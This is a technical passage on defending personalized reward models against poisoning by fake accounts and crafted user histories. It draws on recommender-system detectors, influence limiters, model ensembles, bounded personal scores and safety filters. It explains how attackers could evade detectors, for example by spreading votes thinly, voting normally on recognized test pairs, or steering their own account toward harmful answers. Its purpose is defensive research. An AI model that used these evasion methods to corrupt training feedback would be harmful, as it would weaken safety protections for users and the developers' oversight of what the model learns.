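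In the same conference session, Hurley, Cheng and Zhang reported that a carefully designed statistical detector could still catch attacks that evade PCA. Their detector is based on Neyman-Pearson theory and uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a user's data if the user is an attacker divided by its probability if the user is honest. For a fixed rate of false alarms, no other test catches more attackers. This guarantee holds only if the developer knows both probabilities, and in practice the developer has to estimate the one for attackers. Hurley and colleagues left open whether an effective fake profile could be statistically identical to a genuine one.

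### Recent attacks, and a limit on small ones

More recent detectors use links between accounts. STOP, described by Feng, Yang and colleagues in *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, connects users who have rated several of the same items and searches the resulting network for unusual patterns. One set of tests added 60 fake profiles, made by the optimizing attack Leg-UP, to about 6,000 genuine users of a film site. STOP caught all 60 and flagged almost no honest users. Five other detectors caught 60% to 100% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.2% to 7.5% of honest users.

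STOP did much worse when there were very few fake accounts. On data from the Chinese review site Douban, when 0.1% of accounts were fake, it caught all the fakes in five attacks and none in the other four. Two of those four were the old random and bandwagon attacks, so the fakes seem to have escaped more because they were few than because they were cleverly disguised. At 0.2%, STOP missed only one attack completely. The paper doesn't show that attacks this small achieve anything, because the success measure reported beside these results mostly fell as fakes were added.

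STOP's running time also grows with the square of the number of users. It took 32 minutes for the 6,000 film users, so a million accounts would take about 20 months on the same computer.

Researchers created nearly all the fake profiles in these experiments themselves. *Securing rating aggregation systems using statistical detectors and trust* (2009) says that the lack of unfair ratings from real people makes realistic testing difficult. It also warns that unfair ratings are especially hard to handle when an item has few honest ones. Both problems apply to reward models, because no public collection of real crafted histories appears to exist and few people vote on unusual subjects.

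### What survives the move to comparisons

Most of these statistics require many people to rate the same item, but in ordinary chatbot use, two people rarely judge the same pair of answers. If only one person has judged a pair, the pair's average is that person's vote, so the deviation RDMA measures is zero. DegSim and STOP can't compare or connect accounts that have judged no pair in common. PCA needs a nearly full table because it can't handle missing values, as Gunes (2024) notes in *A novel clustered-based detection method for shilling attack in private environments*. Length and timing still work because they depend only on how many votes an account casts and when.

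The obvious substitute for an item's average is the shared part's prediction. The following adaptations are inferences from the formulas, and no published study appears to have tested them on a personalized reward model. If $p_j$ is the probability that the default model gives to an account's $j$-th vote, the account's average surprise is

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_j$$

Someone who always makes choices that the model rated at 80% has a surprise score of 0.22, and someone who always makes the opposite choice scores 1.61. But if the developer has already trained the model on false votes, it may rate those votes at 90%, and the fake accounts' score would drop to 0.11. Williams saw the same effect in recommender systems, where the largest attacks changed the dataset's statistics so much that the fake profiles began to look normal.

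The predictions should therefore come from a model that has never trained on the votes it is checking. Checking each of ten random groups of accounts with a model trained on the other nine isn't enough, because about nine-tenths of the fake accounts would still be in the training data. It would be safer to use a model trained only on votes from raters the developer has vetted, or on votes from before the suspected attack.

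For DegSim, a developer could compare the direction in which each account's votes would push the shared part of the model. Two accounts can push it the same way even if they have never judged the same pair. Two honest people with the same taste can do this too, so this measure also needs a comparison with ordinary users.

IVD probably carries over best. The developer would train one copy of the model with a block of new votes and one without it, then compare their margins on a fixed set of safe and harmful answers. As in IVD, the starting point should stay fixed. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, an attacker can lower the margins a little at a time without triggering an alarm.

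Timing checks would have to track votes across a subject instead of on a single item. Suppose honest users cast 200 votes a year on a rare subject, or about four a week. If an attacker added 100 votes in one week, the spike would be obvious. If the attacker spread them over a year, they would add only about two votes a week, which is within normal variation. The yearly total would still be 300 instead of the expected 200, and chance would almost never produce that difference. The yearly check works only if the developer knows that interest in the subject has not grown.

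Privacy protection can make crafted histories harder to detect. Gunes studied recommenders in which users add random noise to their ratings before sending them, and notes that the noise makes fake profiles less alike and harder to find. A developer who deletes the link between votes and accounts before training also protects privacy, but can no longer check any account's history.

### A proposal: common test pairs

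A developer could restore item averages by showing the same pairs of answers to many users, though no published system appears to do this for that purpose. Shams and Leith provide a partial precedent. They suggest asking randomly chosen users to rate new items, because a random choice is less likely to pick a fake account. They would keep unrequested ratings of those items out of training until enough trusted ones have arrived.

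Each test pair could contain two acceptable answers that differ in one of the qualities the basis rewards measure, such as bluntness. Neither answer should be harmful. The developer would mix these pairs with ordinary comparisons and learn from randomly chosen users how often people pick each answer. The developer could then compute statistics such as RDMA and DegSim from an account's votes on the test pairs, since the averages and shared items they require would again be available.

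A larger pool of test pairs is harder for an attacker to recognize but leaves fewer votes per pair. If a million accounts each judge one test pair, a pool of 50 pairs gives 20,000 votes per pair, enough to estimate each average to within about a third of a percentage point. An attacker with 100 accounts, though, would see the same pairs repeatedly, recognize them as tests and vote normally on them. With 10,000 pairs, those 100 accounts would probably see at most one repeat, but each pair would get only 100 votes, and its average would have an error of about 5 percentage points.

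An attacker who recognizes the test pairs may vote normally on them and falsely elsewhere. To detect this, the developer can fit one set of user weights to the account's votes on the test pairs and another to its other votes. The two sets should roughly agree for an honest user but would disagree for this attacker. With only a few votes of each kind, they would often disagree by chance even for an honest user.

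The median Chatbot Arena user makes seven comparisons. If one comparison in 20 were a test, most users with that many would never see a test. The developer would therefore have to show test pairs early, before relying on an account's other votes.

### Speed against stealth

How many votes does it take to expose an attacker? Suppose that on pairs with a safe and a mildly harmful answer, honest users choose the harmful one 20% of the time and attackers 90% of the time. If an account has chosen the harmful answer $s$ times in $m$ comparisons, the likelihood ratio is

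$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{0.9}{0.2}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{0.1}{0.8}\right)^{m-s}$$

Each harmful choice multiplies the ratio by 4.5, and each safe choice divides it by 8. To find how fast the evidence grows on average against a real attacker, take logarithms:

$$0.9\log(4.5)-0.1\log(8)\approx 1.15$$

Evidence of 1,000 to 1 requires a total of $\log(1000)\approx 6.9$, so it takes about six comparisons. If attackers choose the harmful answer only 30% of the time, the average gain falls to 0.028 and the same evidence takes about 245 comparisons. The last column shows how many more harmful votes the attacker has cast by then than an honest user would have:

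| How often attackers choose the harmful answer | Comparisons needed for 1,000 to 1 | Extra harmful votes by then |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 4 |
| 50% | 31 | 9 |
| 30% | 245 | 25 |
| 25% | 936 | 47 |

An attacker whose rate stays close to the honest one adds false votes more slowly, but gets more of them into the data before the account is exposed. Halving a small difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of comparisons the detector needs, so the number of false votes roughly doubles.

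These figures assume that the developer has guessed the attacker's rate correctly. On a test designed for the 90% attacker, the 30% attacker would look increasingly honest, because that attacker mostly makes safe choices. The developer therefore has to run several versions of the test. The developer can safely check each version after every vote, because an honest user who follows the 20% pattern has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching a ratio of 1,000.

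This test counts only comparisons that include a harmful answer. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, it takes about 3,000 prompts to collect six of them. The test would also miss an attack that uses harmless subjects to move the user's weights, as in the gardening example. Test pairs would help with both problems if attackers also vote differently from honest users on those pairs.

An attacker could also spread the votes over many accounts, so that none of them has 245 comparisons. Suppose 100 fake accounts each make seven such comparisons and choose the harmful answer 30% of the time. Each account looks ordinary, but together their 700 votes give evidence of more than 300 million to 1. That figure is valid only if the developer chose the group for a reason other than its votes, such as a shared payment card or sign-ups within the same hour. Picking the most suspicious votes first and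 then testing them as a group proves nothing, because the number of possible groups of 100 among a million accounts has more than 400 digits, and some groups of honest users will look far worse than this by chance.

### Why most flagged accounts are honest

Suppose 1,000 of a service's million accounts belong to attackers, and a test catches 95% of attackers but wrongly flags 1% of honest users. The test would flag 950 attackers and 9,990 honest users, so about 91% of the flagged accounts would be honest.

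The same arithmetic applies to the likelihood ratio. Before the test, the odds that an account is fake are 1 to 999, so a ratio of 1,000 to 1 raises them only to about even. To be 99% sure that an account is fake, the developer needs a ratio of about 100,000 to 1, which takes about ten comparisons for the 90% attacker and 408 for the 30% attacker.

STOP's false-alarm rate was close to zero, but in tests on only a few thousand people. Even if a detector flags none of 6,000 honest users, its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.05%, or about 500 in a million accounts. Attackers also make up 0.1% of all accounts in this example, and at that share STOP completely missed four attacks on Douban.

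A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If such a test had the same error rates, running it on the flagged accounts would leave about 903 attackers and 100 honest users still flagged. But two statistics computed from the same votes usually make the same mistakes, because a person whose unusual taste triggers one will probably trigger the other. Sign-up or payment records would therefore make a better second test than another analysis of preferences.

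### People with rare tastes

False alarms affect some groups of users more than others. If all 9,990 wrongly flagged users belonged to a group that makes up 2% of honest users, the test would flag half of that group. Williams points out that serving people with unusual tastes is one of the main strengths of collaborative recommenders, but that it also makes these users hard to distinguish from attackers. Average error rose only slightly when Williams excluded 3% of honest profiles, but the exclusions may still have done harm. An average over everyone would hide the loss to a few people with rare tastes, who can no longer benefit from one another's ratings.

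Testing for stealthy attackers makes this worse. Suppose the crime novelist who likes blunt descriptions of violence chooses the mildly harmful answer half the time. The test for the 90% attacker clears the novelist, because that rate fits an honest user better than it fits the attacker. The test for the 30% attacker reaches 1,000 to 1 against the novelist after about 51 comparisons, far fewer than it would need for an actual 30% attacker.

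Honest people can also act together. In 2008, many fans of the video game *Spore* used its ratings page to protest its copy-protection software. A timing check would have correctly flagged a burst of ratings, but they came from many people, not one person with many accounts.

If a detector wrongly excludes users with unusual preferences from a personalized reward model's training data, too few may remain for any of the shared basis rewards to represent their taste. Adjusting a user's own weights can't restore it. Before using a detector, a developer should therefore measure false alarms separately for groups with unusual preferences, as well as for all users together.

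### Responses milder than exclusion

Another option is to reduce an account's influence in proportion to the probability $P$ that it is fake. Williams describes a rule that does this by multiplying a neighbour's similarity by $1-P$. In the million-account example, $P$ is about 9% for a flagged account, so flagged attackers would keep 91% of their influence. Williams got the best results by excluding suspects, but measured only the benefit to the recommender, not the harm to the people excluded. Discounting makes more sense when the strength of the evidence varies a lot between accounts.

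The developer can also collect more evidence before acting. Answering a few extra test pairs takes each flagged user a few moments, whereas reviewing all 10,940 flagged accounts by hand would take about 900 hours at five minutes each. It would make sense to use the test pairs first and keep human review for accounts that remain suspicious. The developer could also hold back a flagged account's votes until later ones confirm them, much as the memory system CAPTURE quarantines doubtful preferences. An attacker can supply that confirmation too, but only by casting more votes.

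The fairest response to fake-account attacks is probably to leave the suspicious votes out of shared training but keep using them for the account's own scores. Shams and Leith similarly discard suspicious ratings but continue to make recommendations to the accounts that supplied them. Under this response, the novelist would still get blunt answers, but other people with the same taste would no longer benefit from the novelist's votes. It doesn't stop an own-account attack, because the false votes still set the attacker's weights.

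## Limiting the influence of untrusted accounts

Every detector misses some attackers and flags some honest people, so a developer may prefer a defence that doesn't depend on telling them apart. For example, the developer can give every new account very little influence and let it earn more, so that an attacker has to do useful work before doing much damage.

### Influence that accounts have to earn

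Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a recommender defence of this kind, called the influence limiter. It keeps a separate record for each target user, meaning the person who receives the recommendations, and handles ratings in the order they arrive:

1. Another account rates an item, and the system works out how far this rating would move its prediction for the target user.
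2. The system allows only part of that move, so that the largest possible increase in error is no greater than the account's current allowance.
3. When the target user later rates the item, the system checks whether the move made the prediction better or worse, and adds the difference to the account's allowance or subtracts it.

Every account starts with an allowance of $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand and $c$ is the total damage the developer will tolerate. With $c=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, an account with no record can do at most 0.001 units of damage.

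Suppose each prediction is the probability that the target user will like an item, and the error is the squared gap between that probability and the outcome, so it can't exceed 1. The system can then enforce the limit by multiplying the proposed change in the prediction by the account's allowance. For example, if a newcomer has an allowance of 0.001 and their rating would raise the prediction from 0.5 to 0.8, the system raises it to only 0.5003. If the target user likes the item, the error falls by 0.0003 and the newcomer's allowance grows to 0.0013. If not, the error rises by 0.0003 and the allowance shrinks to 0.0007.

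An account that keeps making ratings as helpful as this one increases its allowance by about 30% per rating at first and reaches full influence after 28 such ratings. An account that keeps doing damage uses up its allowance. Whatever the order of an account's ratings, its damage can exceed its help by at most 0.001, so 1,000 fake accounts can do at most 1 in total net damage. That equals the damage from turning one confident, correct prediction into a completely wrong one. This guarantee requires only mild assumptions about the attack and none about the share of honest raters. Raters who want as much influence as possible do best by rating honestly.

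### What honest users lose

The limiter also restricts the influence of honest new accounts. In the example, an honest account's first 28 ratings could have reduced the target user's total error by 5.9, but they reduce it by only 1.1. Resnick and Sami prove that the information discarded from each genuine rater grows slowly, at most in proportion to $\log(n/c)$. Withstanding a million fake accounts instead of a thousand raises the number of helpful ratings needed for full influence from 28 to 54.

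They also prove that no other method can do fundamentally better. Any system that limits the immediate damage from $n$ fake accounts to $c$ must, in the worst case, discard information of order $\log(n/c)$ from each genuine rater. The proof uses fake accounts that rate at random. If 1,000 accounts guess between two equally likely outcomes, about one will be right ten times in a row. With a million, about one will be right twenty times in a row. A system that may face more fake accounts therefore needs a longer record before it can trust anyone.

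If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, no record is long enough to justify trusting an account, and a system can stay within its damage limit only by ignoring all raters. No useful recommender can therefore resist unlimited fake accounts, so something outside the algorithm, such as the cost of an account, has to limit their number.

### Why the limiter is hard to use on a reward model

The limiter depends on honest reports from the target user, and chatbot users give few of them. After seven helpful ratings, the median number of comparisons in the Chatbot Arena data, another account's allowance for that user would be about 0.006. Other people's votes would have almost no effect on the user's scores, which removes the main benefit of a shared model. Resnick and Sami allow a group of people who receive identical recommendations to count as one target, but they leave open how to combine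 information safely from several targets. If a developer pooled everyone's reports, fake accounts could confirm each other's votes.

The limiter also measures contributions one at a time, whereas developers usually train reward models on large batches. Thousands of votes then change the same parameters together, and no single vote has a clear effect. A developer could add votes in small blocks and measure the change after each, but could then only credit or blame the whole block, which might contain votes from both an attacker and honest users.

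A more serious gap is that the guarantee covers only immediate damage to the prediction for the rated item. Resnick and Sami say that an attacker can also use a rating to distort later predictions, and leave this problem open. In a reward model, delayed damage is probably the main danger, because every vote changes the scores of answers to other prompts. Suppose a vote lowers the error on its own pair by 0.01 but raises the error on 1,000 other pairs by 0.001 each. Total error rises by 0.99, yet the limiter would reward the account for the vote.

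The limiter also doesn't distinguish between subjects. An account could earn full influence with honest votes on cooking, then use it all to promote one harmful answer. The total would stay within the limit, but few developers would think better recipes made up for dangerous advice. They could track influence separately for comparisons that involve safety, but such comparisons are rare, so honest users would take even longer to earn it.

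A fixed cap is easier to apply. The developer limits how far an account's combined votes can push the shared part in each training step. LoRe already does something similar by averaging within accounts. If no account can push the shared part by more than $C$, $n$ fake accounts together can't push it by more than $nC$. This covers delayed damage to the extent that the developer can calculate how such a push would change other scores. But an honest account with a long record gets no more influence than a new one.

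None of these limits stops an own-account attack.

### Recommenders that discount false data

In some recommenders, a user's own ratings gradually cancel the effect of false profiles. Yan and Van Roy prove this in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) for a class of algorithms they call linear. A linear algorithm learns a probability distribution over users' tastes. When it trains on honest and false profiles together, the distribution it learns is a weighted average of the ones it would have learned from each set alone.

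If a share $r$ of the profiles is false, the combined model gives any series of ratings at least $1-r$ times the probability that the honest model gives it. The logarithm of that factor limits the total damage over all of a user's ratings, so the average over the first $k$ ratings is

$$\text{distortion}\ \le\ \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

Distortion here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For ratings that are simply positive or negative, the average loss of accuracy is at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/(1-r))/2k}$. This formula gives the following limits, in percentage points:

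| Products the user has rated | 1% of profiles false | 10% false | 50% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 29.4 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 22.3 |
| 21 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 5.9 |

In an example from Yan and Van Roy, a recommender system is right 80% of the time without an attack, and attackers then supply 10% of the ratings. The system can keep its accuracy at 75% if every new user rates 21 products before receiving recommendations, even if the attackers know the algorithm and all the honest data.

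Nearest-neighbour recommenders offer no such protection. Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which half of the profiles are fake, and each fake copies a real profile but fills its gaps with wrong ratings. The fakes remain as similar to a user as the real profiles do, no matter how many products the user rates, and the typical distortion stays at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. P-GenRM also uses data from similar users, so it may have the same weakness.

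They then tested three algorithms on Netflix ratings, with 4,000 real users and up to 4,000 fake ones who promoted half of the 500 films. For users with long histories, the linear algorithm and one that becomes approximately linear with enough data were distorted much less than the nearest-neighbour algorithm. These two algorithms were also more accurate in this comparison. None of the three was competitive with Netflix's own system.

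The guarantee holds only on average over products and users, so a segment attack is still possible. Suppose 10% of profiles are fake, and all imitate a taste shared by 1% of honest users. For a user who has shown that taste, the fake profiles outnumber the matching honest ones by about 11 to 1, so they determine the prediction for the attacker's product while barely changing the average over all users.

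*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) presents a protocol that guarantees every group of honest users does nearly as well as if it had known in advance which items to choose. The guarantee holds for all groups at once, even those with incompatible tastes, and the worst-case loss per user doesn't depend on the number of users. But the protocol is for repeated decisions about the same items, such as restaurants or films, and a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice. It also limits the damage per malicious user, so an attacker with more accounts can still do more damage.

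LoRe isn't linear in Yan and Van Roy's sense, because honest and false votes change the same basis rewards. A developer could get a similar guarantee by training one model on votes from vetted raters and another on everyone's votes. The system would start each new user with equal weight on the two models, then shift weight towards whichever better predicts that user's votes. For any user, the combined model's total loss would exceed the vetted model's by at most $\ln 2$, which is the loss from a single coin-flip guess.

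But that guarantee covers only the pairs the user judges. False votes could produce a model that predicts the user's everyday choices well, gains most of the weight, and favours harmful answers on pairs the user has never seen.

### Majority votes among separately trained models

A developer can also train many models so that a few fake accounts affect only some of them. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains each recommender on a random sample of users. In the main experiments, each recommender picks one film for every user in its sample, and the system shows each user the ten films picked for them most often. Many samples contain no fake users, so the fakes can't affect the recommenders trained on those samples.

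PORE uses the votes to calculate how many of a user's ten recommendations would survive any attack with $e$ fake users. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows everything about the system and can rate every film. In the standard experiments, Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 recommenders, and the probability that the calculation was wrong for even one user was at most 0.1%.

Without an attack, the ensemble was about as accurate as a single recommender. On the dataset with 943 users, 33.3% of its recommendations were films the user had rated, compared with 33.1% for a single item-based recommender. On a dataset with 6,040 users, the figures were 26.3% and 27.0%.

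The protection weakens quickly as fake users join. With samples of 200 users out of 943, about 79% of samples contain no fake users if one has joined, but only 9% if ten have. At this sample size, the paper's formula guarantees almost nothing against ten fake users. Smaller samples would withstand more fakes, but each recommender would learn from less data. The calculation also requires starting with a clean set of ratings.

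PORE's guarantee covers only attacks that try to make recommendations worse in general. If six of ten recommendations are safe from removal, an attacker may still control the other four, and one harmful answer may be all the attacker wants. Jia and colleagues leave attacks that promote a chosen item to future work.

A choice between a safe and a harmful answer is easier to protect because there are only two options. Suppose a developer randomly divides accounts into 101 groups, trains one reward model on each group and lets the models vote on every pair. Each fake account belongs to one group, so it can change at most one model's vote. If 81 models prefer the safe answer without an attack, 30 fake accounts can't change the result, however they vote and however long they wait. With 31, an attacker could succeed if each account landed in a different group and reversed the preference of that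 group's model.

LoRe's small trainable layer would make 101 models practical to train, but each would learn from only 1% of the accounts. More protection requires more groups, and withstanding 300 fake accounts takes at least 601, even if all the models agree when there is no attack. No published study appears to have tested this defense on a personalized reward model.

### Attackers who adapt during training

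When developers update a model continually, attackers can watch the results and adjust. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on what such an attacker can achieve. In the paper's setting, data arrive one point at a time, and each point is false with a fixed probability. The attacker sees everything the model has learned so far and can submit any point within set limits.

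The simplest case is a running estimate of an average, which moves a small step towards each new value. If 5% of the values are false and always lie 1 above the true average, the estimate settles about 0.05 too high. The attacker can't do much more because the values are bounded. For linear models, the limit on the attacker's influence also depends on the learning rate and on a penalty that keeps the model's weights small, similar to the one that keeps a single user's weights near the default. A developer can calculate this limit for several settings and choose the best compromise between robustness and accuracy.

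Bose, Lessard and colleagues tested their calculated limits on image classifiers with 1% to 5% false data, and none of the three attacks exceeded those limits. They then trained a simple reward model on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Both the limits and the attacks showed that a poor choice of learning rate and penalty left the model vulnerable.

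Of the tests of such guarantees, this is the closest to reward modelling. Unlike a personalized reward model, though, the model learned from scores instead of comparisons and had no component for individual users. It also reduced each prompt and answer to 30 numbers, whereas LoRe's basis rewards use 4,096. The researchers leave deep networks to future work. The fixed probability is also a strong assumption, since fake accounts can submit many votes in a short time or concentrate on a subject where few honest people vote.

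The calculation lets a developer choose which errors to limit. The image tests measured errors on ordinary data, but a developer could instead use pairs of safe and harmful answers to get a limit on the damage to safety.

### Attacks on safety feedback

Attackers can also target the feedback that a system uses to protect people. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, studied a video recommender that removes items people are likely to reject with a "Not Interested" button. It sets the strictness of its filter, $\lambda$, from the reports of $Q$ users. For each value of $\lambda$, it calculates $\hat R(\lambda)$, the average share of recommended items that those users reported. It then picks the mildest filter for which

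$$\frac{Q}{Q+1}\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{Q+1}\le\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of unwanted items that the platform will accept. If the users who supply the reports are typical of future users, this keeps the average share of unwanted recommendations at or below $\alpha$.

Using data from the video platform Kuaishou, the researchers had 1% of users coordinate their reports. These 40 people, each reporting at most 1% of the items they saw, reduced the quality of other users' rankings by up to 20%. Only the strictness of the filter changed, not the recommender.

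Such a small group can have this effect because ordinary users rarely press the report button. Ordinary users report about 0.002% of items, so if attackers made up 1% of users and reported 1% of what they saw, they would supply about five-sixths of all reports. They couldn't suppress a chosen type of content, because the filter's strictness doesn't depend on which type people report.

This attack makes the filter too strict, whereas someone seeking harmful answers would want it looser. By the same arithmetic, loosening the filter would probably be much harder. Fake accounts that never report anything lower the average, but an attacker would need as many of them as there are honest users to halve it. A developer who uses similar reports to set a chatbot's safety filter would probably face more danger from attackers who make the chatbot useless than from attackers who disable the filter.

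De Toni and colleagues found that setting the filter separately for each user reduced the effect of coordinated reports on everyone else. This defends well against fake accounts, but it would help an attacker using their own account, who could loosen their filter by never reporting a harmful answer. For serious harms, the developer would need to set a minimum strictness that no user's feedback can lower.

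### The cost of an account

How much protection any limit provides depends on the price of accounts. De Toni and colleagues cite research in which hiring 100 real people to promote a profile cost between $0.80 and $3. At that rate, 1,000 accounts would cost between $8 and $30. Judging chatbot answers takes longer than clicking "like", so the price would probably be higher. But these accounts belong to real people, which makes them harder to detect. Some platforms also let one person open dozens of accounts.

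With the influence limiter, if an account costs $a$, one unit of immediate damage costs the attacker at least $a\,n/c$. At 3 cents an account and $n/c=1{,}000$, this minimum is $30. Raising $n/c$ to a million increases it to $30,000, while the number of helpful ratings an honest account needs for full influence only rises from 28 to 54. Raising $n/c$ therefore favours the developer if honest users stay long enough to earn their influence, but most chatbot users vote too rarely to do so.

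The developer can instead make accounts more expensive. If only subscribers who pay $20 a month can influence the shared part, 1,000 accounts cost $20,000 a month. Yan and Van Roy suggest that asking for a credit card number could limit fake identities, but warn that this would intrude on privacy and drive people away on services without payments. Training only on paying customers' votes would also leave other people's tastes out of the basis rewards. A milder rule would let each user's votes set that user's own scores but require verification before those votes affect anyone else's.

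Attackers can also buy established accounts. Under the influence limiter, the buyer could use influence that an honest owner had earned, so a developer should probably reset an account's allowance when there are signs that it has a new owner.

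## Limiting what personalization may change

Limits on untrusted accounts protect other people, but they don't stop users from crafting their own histories. A developer can instead assume that some histories are false and restrict what any history can change. The four main ways to do this are to add a safety score that no history affects, cap the size of the personal score, block unsafe answers outright, or let users adjust only named traits such as tone and length.

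### A safety score outside the user part

The simplest design adds two scores:

$$r_h(x,y)=s(x,y)+u_h(x,y)$$

Here $s$ is a safety score that is the same for everyone, and $u_h$ is the personal score based on history $h$. *SafeCRS* (2026) notes that Meta's Llama 2 already used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The handcrafted safety feature suggested by Barreto and colleagues would also fit this design, as long as the developer fixes its weight so that no user's votes can change it.

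A fixed safety score is not enough if the personal score can outweigh it. If $s$ puts the safe answer 3 points ahead and $u_h$ puts the harmful one 5 points ahead, the harmful answer wins by 2. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, object to such sums in general because a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. In their view, helpfulness doesn't make a privacy violation acceptable. They would treat safety as a constraint that overrides preferences, and let the context determine which constraints apply. This is risky in a personalized system that infers the context partly from the user's history, because a crafted history could switch a constraint off.

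The design also assumes that $s$ measures only safety. If the developer trained it on ordinary users' votes, fake accounts could corrupt it, but honest votes can distort it too. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) trained a single reward model on preferences from a crowd in which the majority shared one goal and supplied ten times as much data as the others. The model scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, as intended, but it also overrated behaviour that suited the majority. A safety score learned this way would penalize minority tastes as if they were dangerous. According to the paper, the weight given to such a score also needs careful tuning, especially when the two scores have very different scales.

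### What a bounded personal score buys

A developer can keep the personal score between $-c$ and $c$, for example by replacing the raw score $z$ with $c\tanh(z/c)$. This works for any kind of user part, including encoders and written profiles, because it limits only the final number. A harmful answer's personal score can then exceed a safe answer's by at most $2c$.

How much that changes the policy's behaviour depends on a second number. Write the closed formula for a trained policy with $b=1/\eta$, so that a small $b$ means that reward counts for a lot. The odds of a harmful answer $y^-$ against a safe answer $y^+$ are then

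$$\frac{\pi_h(y^-)}{\pi_h(y^+)}=\frac{\pi_0(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^+)}\; e^{(s(y^-)-s(y^+))/b}\; e^{(u_h(y^-)-u_h(y^+))/b}$$

Only the last factor depends on the history, and it can't exceed $e^{2c/b}$. The same limit holds when all harmful answers together are compared with all safe ones, because the personal score multiplies each answer's weight by a factor between $e^{-c/b}$ and $e^{c/b}$.

Suppose $c=0.5$, the starting model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000, and the safety score doesn't distinguish the two kinds of answer:

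| $b$ | Largest change in the odds | Largest share of harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 13 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 96 |

The cap on the reward is the same in every row, so a small cap doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. How much behaviour can change depends only on the ratio $c/b$. A developer who wants to prevent any history from more than doubling the odds has to keep $c$ at or below $\tfrac{b}{2}\ln 2$, which is about 0.035 when $b=0.1$.

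The table compares the attacker with a user whose personal score is the same for both answers. If a newcomer's personal score is already higher for the safe answer, a crafted history can remove that advantage and then reverse it, so the odds can change by up to $e^{4c/b}$. It is therefore best to start newcomers with a personal score of zero.

The cap works much better together with a fixed safety score. If $s$ puts the safe answer ahead by more than $2c$, no history can make the harmful answer score higher. With $c=0.5$ and $b=0.1$, the worst history reduces a lead of 1.5 to 0.5, and the harmful answer is still 148 times rarer, relative to the safe one, than in the starting model. A lead of only 0.8 falls to −0.2, and the harmful answer becomes about 7 times more common by the same measure. Making $b$ smaller strengthens the protection in the first case and the attack in the second.

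A bounded personal score also makes auditing easier. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system is hard to evaluate when it keeps adapting and behaves differently for each user. If the personal score is capped, an auditor can test the policy once with that score switched off. If harmful answers make up one in 100,000 on the riskiest prompts, and $2c/b=1$, no user's rate on those prompts can exceed about 2.7 in 100,000.

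That guarantee assumes that training reaches the formula's solution and that the starting model stays fixed. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) relies on reference policies (another name for starting models) to prevent uncontrolled drift. But if the developer uses each newly trained policy as the starting model for the next round, the limits from each round multiply. Ten rounds at $b=1$ permit the same 22,000-fold change as one round at $b=0.1$.

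Guided decoding has a similar problem because the reward acts on every word. A history that can raise the probability of each word by at most 1%, in relative terms, can raise the probability of a particular 200-word answer about sevenfold. With a limit of 10% per word, the probability can rise by a factor of about 190 million. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole answer.

### Picking from a fixed set of candidates

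Best-of-$n$ selection limits the damage without any cap on the score. If the policy gives a harmful answer once in 1,000, the chance that 16 candidates include at least one is

$$1-0.999^{16}\approx 1.6\%$$

A random pick from the candidate pool would show a harmful answer 0.1% of the time. A crafted history can raise that rate at most sixteenfold, to 1.6%, even if it makes the reward model always prefer harmful answers. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) list this dependence on the candidate pool as a drawback of this kind of personalization in *Beyond a Global Norm*, but it is an advantage for a defender.

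A cap $c$ on the size of the personal score protects less when choosing among candidate answers than it does in training. Only the order of the candidates matters, so even a tiny personal score can decide between two answers whose shared scores are almost equal. The cap helps when the safety score separates the answers by more than $2c$, because the personal score then can't change their order.

The 1.6% chance is for one request, and someone attacking through their own account can ask again. Over 100 requests, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is about 80% if the history always causes a harmful candidate to be selected when there is one, compared with 10% if candidates are picked at random. The attacker can also look for a prompt that the policy answers harmfully more often. If one in 20 answers to that prompt is harmful, a set of 16 candidates has a 56% chance of including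 at least one harmful answer.

The protection of a fixed candidate pool disappears if the developer trains the policy to imitate the selected answers. In the worst case, the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.1% to 1.6% after the first round, 23% after the second and 98% after the third. To keep the protection, the developer should leave the selected answers out of training, or at least choose the training answers without using the personal score.

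### Filters, and safety models that are wrong

A filter removes every answer whose safety score falls below a threshold, and the personal score ranks the rest. This avoids the main weakness of adding the two scores, because a high personal score cannot restore a blocked answer. It works only if the filter detects harm reliably, including in the unusual answers that a crafted history favours.

Suppose the filter catches 99% of harmful answers and never blocks a safe one. Normally, with one harmful draft in 1,000, only one answer in 100,000 would be harmful and get through. In the last row of the table, however, a crafted history has made 96% of drafts harmful. If the system refuses whenever the filter blocks a draft, about 1% of requests still produce a harmful answer. If it instead writes new drafts until one passes, 18% do. Training the policy to avoid blocked answers leads to the same 18%,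 because the personal score then raises the odds of the harmful answers that the filter misses. Refusing is therefore safer than trying again, and the personal score needs to be bounded even when there is a filter.

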